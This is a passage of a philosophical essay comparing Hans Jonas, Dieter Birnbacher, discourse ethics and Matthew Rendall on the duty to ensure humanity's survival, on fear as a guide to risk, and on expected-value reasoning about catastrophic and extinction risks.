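A total utilitarian favors having successors if their welfare level will be 4, because total welfare rises from 50 to 90. If it will be −1, the total utilitarian prefers no successors. An average utilitarian prefers none in either case. Patzig sees no duty to have successors, while Jonas requires them even at −1, provided their lives are genuinely human.

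Birnbacher says that an average utilitarian would give an answer similar to Patzig's. This is only roughly right. If the successors would live at 6, they would raise the average to 5.5, so the average utilitarian would have to want them, while Patzig would still see no duty. The average view also has a strange result if the successors would live at 4. They would be glad to be alive and would harm nobody, yet on this view it would be better if they never existed, only because the people before them were slightly happier.

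The total view also has a strange result. Fifty successors at 1 would bring the total to 100, more than ten successors at 4 would. A total utilitarian must therefore prefer a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one that lives well. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion".

Patzig's position raises a more serious problem for Birnbacher, because it bears on the foundation of his theory. If everyone accepts that satisfaction is good, it follows that we have a reason to satisfy the wants of whoever will exist, but not that we have a reason to create people so that more wants are satisfied. Patzig can accept the first claim and reject the second without believing in purposes in nature or in God. To get to the second, Birnbacher needs the premise that additional good lives make the world better. He may be right, but this premise is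 disputed, as Jonas's axiom is. Birnbacher can explain what we owe to the people who will live without metaphysics, but his claim that there ought to be people, like Jonas's, depends on a premise that a reasonable opponent can reject.

A follower of Jonas might add that the total view makes the survival of humanity depend on a forecast. If experts predicted misery, we would have a reason to let humanity end, and later people would never get the chance to prove them wrong. Jonas wrote that humanity begins anew with every child. But a total utilitarian can take the chance of recovery into account. If ten successors at −1 were followed by another ten at 4, the total would be 80, still better than 50. So the total view would give us a reason to let humanity end only if the misery were likely to outweigh everything good that came after it. If the misery were going to be permanent, Jonas's duty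 would require people to have children who would wish they had never been born. He could defend this only by insisting that we do not owe the duty to those children.

Birnbacher and Jonas also differ about what has to survive. Birnbacher's "moral disaster" is the end of all conscious life, not just human life. If another species flourished in our place and felt as much as we do, a total utilitarian might have little to regret. Jonas would have to ask whether that species was capable of responsibility.

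### The discourse-ethical alternative

Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017), a German philosopher who debated with Jonas, tried to base the duty on what we do when we argue. Anyone who seriously asserts something claims that it is true and that others could in principle be convinced of it. She thereby treats everyone who might raise an objection as a partner whose reasons count. A sceptic who tries to persuade us that nobody's reasons count relies on what he denies. Apel concluded that we are bound by a principle we have already accepted. As Böhler explains it, this principle allows only those ways of acting that all possible participants in a discussion would agree to under ideal conditions.

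In discourse ethics, future people are possible participants, so their objections count too. Burckhart sees this as an advantage over Jonas, who models responsibility on the one-sided relation between parent and child. Everyone who argues shares responsibility with everyone else, and Burckhart says they must also consider the interests of animals and of the non-living parts of nature.

Böhler, whose work at the Hans Jonas Center in Berlin aimed to combine the two philosophers, rewrites Jonas's imperative accordingly. In his version, the effects of our behavior must be compatible with the permanence of "life capable of responsibility" on earth. The new wording replaces "genuine human life", which Jonas could not define, with an ability we already ascribe to anyone we argue with. We can then also explain what is wrong with the drugged population without appealing to an image of the true human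 being. People who cannot make decisions or give reasons for them can no longer take part in the discussion.

Böhler argues that a person cannot avoid these obligations by refusing to argue, because anyone who acts implicitly claims to be able to justify the action, and so takes on the role of a partner in discussion. Critics still doubt that any argument can supply the final justification that Apel wanted. Böhler mentions that Jürgen Habermas, another leading discourse ethicist, thought this ambition was outdated.

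It is also unclear how much the principle requires. Apel refused to derive limits on genetic engineering from it. He said that discourse ethics had only a formal norm, that people should settle all conflicts by argument. Böhler thinks this is far too little and that a closer look at what arguing presupposes will yield concrete duties. But the more concrete these duties become, the harder it is to believe that everyone who argues has already accepted them.

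The duty to ensure that humanity continues is a good test. If everyone alive agreed, after a full and fair discussion, to have no more children, they would violate Böhler's imperative. Yet no objection would go unheard, because the people who might have objected would never exist. A duty to listen to everyone who could join a discussion therefore doesn't imply a duty to ensure that such people always exist.

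## Fear, probability and the risk of catastrophe

Jonas and Birnbacher agree, for different reasons, that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss. They still have to say how large a chance of it, if any, we may accept in return for a technology's benefits. Jonas gives priority to well-grounded predictions of disaster. Birnbacher starts from expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, but he thinks we need to be more cautious than we would be if we relied on expected value alone.

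In his Warsaw lecture, Birnbacher places the heuristics of fear in what he calls the pessimistic paradigm of future ethics. Optimists such as Condorcet and Rawls expect later generations to be better off and think our main duty is to continue progress. Pessimists think later generations may be worse off, so we should first preserve what we have and avert harm. Among the pessimists, Malthus's followers feared overpopulation, the eugenicists of the 19th century feared that human heredity would degenerate, and many ecologists fear for the natural conditions of human life. Although this groups Jonas with the eugenicists, Birnbacher describes the paradigm without arguing against it. He also notes that some thinkers belong to both camps, such as John Stuart Mill, who believed in progress but hoped economic growth would stop before it spoiled the earth.

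### Fear as a guide

Birnbacher says much more about fear in *Emotions Within the Bounds of Pure Reason* (2010), a chapter that never mentions Jonas. It examines why experts and the public disagree about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Many engineers regard the public's fears as purely emotional and think planners should ignore them. Their method, which Birnbacher calls Bayesianism, is to choose the option with the highest expected value. By this method, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is as bad as one certain death, but most people would find the first much more alarming.

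Birnbacher looks for a compromise, so he has to say which emotions can inform a judgment about risk. He excludes moods and bursts of excitement. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read vivid stories about deaths and then estimate how often various risks occur. These readers gave significantly higher estimates than a control group, although the risks were unrelated to the stories. Putting people in a good mood lowered their estimates, and by a larger amount.

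The fears that Birnbacher takes seriously are emotional attitudes, meaning lasting dispositions towards a particular risk. People may hardly notice that they have them. Because such attitudes contain judgments, they can be mistaken, and we can sometimes correct them. Someone who confuses a harmless dog with a dangerous one will probably stop fearing it when she learns of her mistake, but someone with a phobia may go on fearing dogs she knows are harmless. Birnbacher argues that nobody could assess risks without any such attitudes, because calling something a risk already involves judging that a possible outcome would be bad.

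Jonas's heuristics of fear fits this account fairly well, because the fear concerns a particular loss. In a passage reproduced by Gabriel (2018) in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 2*, Jonas writes that we know what is at stake only when we know that it is at stake. In *The Ethics of Long Term Environmental Responsibility*, Birnbacher (2011) observes that people press for action against pollution because they can see and smell it, while climate change is too abstract to prompt the same demand. Imagining its effects in detail could help make up for this abstractness.

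Johnson and Tversky's experiment suggests a danger in Jonas's method, though Birnbacher does not apply it to Jonas. People who have just pictured a ruined planet may be worse at estimating how likely that is. Jonas can reply that fear only helps us judge how bad an outcome would be, and that we must use evidence to judge whether the prediction is well grounded.

Some defenders of intuition give emotions a larger role. Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten argue that disgust can protect us from bad food more effectively than deliberation. A contributor to STIAS, the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study, suggests that Jonas's heuristic may likewise be a more reliable guide to catastrophic risks than cost-benefit analysis. Birnbacher replies to Gigerenzer and Selten, on Bayesian grounds, that we can call an emotion reliable only if we measure it against an independent standard. We can count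 how many people fall ill from spoiled food, but we have no such record for human extinction, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that fear is right more often than calculation.

### Which fears should count

Birnbacher asks which of the features that make a technology frightening a calculation of expected value could include. Many could be included, because the calculation can cover more than money and deaths. Irreversible harm is worse than reversible harm because it lasts longer and leaves people with fewer options. People also want to choose their own risks and keep some control over them, so losing either is a harm. Birnbacher would count unfairness too, such as when one group takes all the profit from a risky activity and another bears all the danger.

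He also takes into account the potential for catastrophe, the factor that matters most for the comparison with Jonas. A society that can cope with a hundred cases of a disease every week may be unable to cope with five thousand in a day, even though the yearly totals are similar. Hospitals run out of beds, companies close and people lose trust in one another. Birnbacher mentions a proposal by R. Wilson to set the social cost of an accident with *n* deaths at *n*². On this formula, one accident that kills a hundred people has a social cost of 10,000, while a hundred accidents that kill one person each have a combined social cost of 100.

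Birnbacher counts fear as a harm in itself, even when it is exaggerated, as long as information does not remove it. This agrees with his view that value depends on how people experience their lives, but it lets back in some of the influences he wants to exclude. He rejects symbolic associations, vividness, familiarity and naturalness as misleading. He points out that coal mining had killed 15,000 people in Germany since 1948 and the country's reactors had killed nobody, yet the public accepted coal far more readily because it was used to it. But if people fear a reactor because it reminds them of the atomic bomb, and no explanation changes their minds, their fear counts against building it even though the association is no evidence of danger. This is defensible because anxious people do suffer, but it also allows anyone who can spread a groundless fear to influence the decision.

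### Where expected value is not enough

Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is harder to include. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the United States looked for an air leak with a lighted candle and started a disastrous fire. Engineers know that people make mistakes, but they cannot calculate the chance of a mistake like this one. Birnbacher thinks they can often deal with the problem by using a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. That doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of, because engineers can't estimate even a range for an outcome they haven't identified.

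He therefore limits the use of expected value to cases where an activity is repeated so often that good outcomes make up for bad ones, no outcome is bad enough to destroy the whole system, and we have identified all the relevant benefits and risks. An insurance company can rely on averages because no single fire puts it out of business. Human extinction would violate the second condition, since nobody would be left to enjoy the gains meant to make up for the loss.

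Birnbacher's other reason for caution is that the people who decide about a technology impose its risks on others. A doctor who would gladly undergo a dangerous operation herself must not assume that her patient feels the same. Most people are averse to severe risks, and he thinks governments should respect this. He still rejects maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome is, because it would forbid too much technological progress. He wants to give bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary calculation does, and to limit how far benefits to most people can justify severe harm to a few.

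This brings Birnbacher close to Jonas, who also argued that we may not stake everything other people have in the hope of a greater good. But unlike a doctor with her patient, we cannot ask the people of 2300 how much risk they would accept. We can only assume that they would be about as cautious as we are. Birnbacher also does not say how much extra weight planners should give to severe harms.

### Forbidding gambles with survival

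Even someone who relies on expected value can defend Birnbacher's practice norm against endangering the human species. Suppose a technology is certain to bring a benefit of 100 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would do 50,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 5, and going ahead has an expected value of 95. If it would end humanity and do a billion units of harm, the expected loss is 100,000, and going ahead has an expected value of −99,900.

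The second gamble would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were below one in ten million. Hardly anyone could estimate the risk of a new technology so exactly. A utilitarian may therefore expect better results from officials who refuse all such gambles than from those who calculate each time.

The political theorist Matthew Rendall argues in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), an early workshop draft, that Jonas's imperative works as a consequentialist decision rule. He says that we should simply rule out apocalyptic gambles, and refers to Birnbacher's 1988 book for comparison. His University of Nottingham profile page describes a book in progress with a similar aim, to justify an absolute ban on risks that could destroy the world without "paranoid risk-aversion".

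Rendall compares Jonas's rule with Pascal's wager. Pascal thought that believers gain infinite happiness if God exists, so even a small chance of God's existence makes it rational to try to believe. But any chance of an infinite gain or loss, however small, has infinite expected value. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions might conceivably cause a depression, which might bring militarists to power, who might start a nuclear war. If the end of humanity were infinitely bad, cutting emissions and increasing them would both have an infinite expected loss, and we could not choose between them. Rendall avoids this by treating the loss as vast but finite. Probabilities then matter again, and since increasing emissions is much more likely to ruin the planet, we have a strong reason to cut them.

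His argument can also give us a reason to follow the gloomier of two forecasts even if we find the other more convincing. Suppose one adviser says that your house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says 1 in 1,000. You think the first has a 60 percent chance of being right and the second 40 percent. Insurance costs $200, and the compensation would be worth $500,000 to you. On the first adviser's figure, the policy is worth only $50. But the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046, which makes the policy worth $230, so it is worth buying.

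Economists often defend discounting by arguing that our descendants will be richer. Rendall, in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy* (2019), replies that they could be richer on average across all climate scenarios and still be poor in some of them. The average is no reason to discount their losses in those scenarios. This also matters for Birnbacher, who expects later people to be better off than we are. Even if he is right about the most likely future, we would still need a rule for the unlikely ones.

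Rendall keeps much of Jonas's rule but gives a different reason for it. Jonas thought the duty to preserve humanity was unconditional. On Rendall's account, a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh that duty, even if we do better by never looking for such a benefit. Rendall's argument also supports the ban on risking extinction much better than it supports Jonas's ban on gambling with the essence of man, since someone who counts only satisfied wants may have no objection to the drugged population.

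### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Both versions of the rule are easiest to follow when there is a safe alternative. Suppose the invented technology would also protect us from another danger, so that abstaining from it carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of the same loss of a billion.

| | Chance of disaster | Expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 in 10,000 | −99,900 | −999,999,900 |
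| Abstain | 1 in 5,000 | −200,000 | −1,000,000,000 |

A ban on every gamble with survival forbids both options. Expected value favors going ahead, because that halves the chance of disaster. Maximin also favors it, but only because the benefit of 100 makes the worst outcome slightly less bad. If the two probabilities were swapped, maximin would still favor going ahead, even though abstaining would then be safer.

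In *Prolegomena zu einer Ethik des Risikos*, a dissertation that Birnbacher examined, Wagner (2003) asks whether Jonas's priority of the bad prognosis can serve as a general principle. He observes that people who warn against risks easily feel they are on the morally safe side. But omissions can be risky too, and risky omissions need justification just as actions do.

Many climate ethicists hold that we must not risk a realistically possible catastrophe if we can avoid it at relatively low cost. The American philosopher Henry Shue supports this with Rawls's argument that maximin is rational in certain special conditions. According to Shue, we can make the costs of ambitious climate policy acceptable, while delay could end civilization. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, reply that the remedies may carry catastrophic risks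 of their own. Nobody knows in enough detail what a global carbon-free energy system would look like, or how to build it in time. A government that imposes unpopular measures may also lose office to one that does nothing about the climate. Steigleder and his co-authors share Shue's sense of urgency, but they think we cannot avoid weighing the risks on both sides.

A defender of Jonas could relax the ban and say that where every option endangers humanity, we should choose the one that endangers it least. In the example above, this rule gives the same answer as expected value. The two still differ when a small gain in safety requires giving up a larger benefit. Lowering the chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,001 saves an expected loss of about 10. A utilitarian would not give up a benefit of 100 for that, but someone who puts survival before everything else would have to.

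### How well grounded must a fear be?

Critics also object that Jonas's rule would paralyze us, since almost any project might conceivably end in disaster. But Jonas gives priority only to well-grounded possibilities and excludes "mere fearful fantasies". Rendall adds that in most cases we have no more reason to fear acting than to fear abstaining. He treats climate change as an exception because we understand how greenhouse gases do their damage, and he also makes an exception for thermonuclear war. Jonas's own list of such dangers was longer and included nuclear reactors, and each addition makes the rule more paralyzing.

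Under Jonas's condition, a little more evidence can turn a fear we may ignore into one that overrides every hope, though Birnbacher does not point this out. He does report a similar jump in how people respond to risk. They tend to ignore catastrophes below a certain probability, perhaps 1 in 100,000, and to worry a great deal about those just above it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher built such a jump into his theory of acceptable risk, so that a danger goes from counting for nothing to being something we must avoid at all costs. For Birnbacher's Bayesian, such jumps do not fit any coherent standard. The best defense of Jonas's condition is to treat it as a practice norm, like a speed limit, which has a sharp boundary even though driving does not become much more dangerous the moment a car exceeds it.

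A utilitarian who calculates without any such boundary has the opposite problem. Rendall takes up Jon Elster's example of television broadcasts that might attract visitors from space. If we have even a vague hunch that broadcasting raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, and extinction counts as a loss of one billion, broadcasting has an expected loss of 1,000. Rendall does not dismiss the worry, and he notes that the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even if the chance was only about three in a million. He also warns that small risks accumulate. At a risk of ten percent per century, a figure he takes from the British government's Stern Review, humanity would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten centuries.

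The comparison with Compton is not quite fair, because physicists could investigate whether the atmosphere would burn, while nobody can investigate whether aliens would destroy or rescue us. Jonas's demand for good evidence works better here than a calculation from hunches, and a utilitarian would be wise to adopt it as part of the norm.

### Calculating with unknown probabilities

Steigleder and colleagues object that utilitarians can use expected values only if they have reliable probabilities. Hillerbrand argues in *Technology Assessment between Risk, Uncertainty and Ignorance* that we mostly lack such probabilities when a technology affects future generations, so methods based on probability no longer apply.

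The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus illustrate the problem. Weitzman estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that the world would warm by more than ten degrees Celsius within two centuries. Nordhaus thought Weitzman exaggerated the danger, because catastrophe would require improbably high climate sensitivity, damages and government complacency. In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier argues that they disagree less about the evidence than about how economists should work. If he is right, better climate data alone will not settle which probabilities to use.

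Rendall replies that a rational person must use the best estimates available, and should sometimes look for more information before deciding. A rough estimate is often enough. If the chance of losing a billion is between one in a million and one in a thousand, the expected loss is between 1,000 and a million. A benefit of 100 is too small to justify the risk anywhere in that range. A benefit of 10,000 would be large enough at the lower end but much too small at the upper end. In that case, Birnbacher's additional caution would count against going ahead.

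Advocates of precaution cannot avoid the problem by refusing to calculate. Hillerbrand (2009), in *Unsicherheiten in der Klimavorhersage als Herausforderung für die Entscheidungstheorie*, argues that the precautionary principle is also inadequate for the particular uncertainties of climate forecasts. Jonas treats uncertainty as a reason to act, but anyone who wants to be cautious still has to know which course of action is cautious.

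Birnbacher offers a partial answer for new technologies. In the Warsaw lecture, he accepts that we can be responsible for risks that nobody has yet defined or measured, because we can justifiably assume from experience with earlier inventions that a little-tested one has hidden dangers. In the later chapter, he finds a "rational core" in the public's reserve towards such technologies. This is as close as he comes to Jonas's preference for the bad prognosis. But the argument applies equally to new technologies meant to protect us, such as an untried method of cooling the planet, so it does not always favor doing without them.
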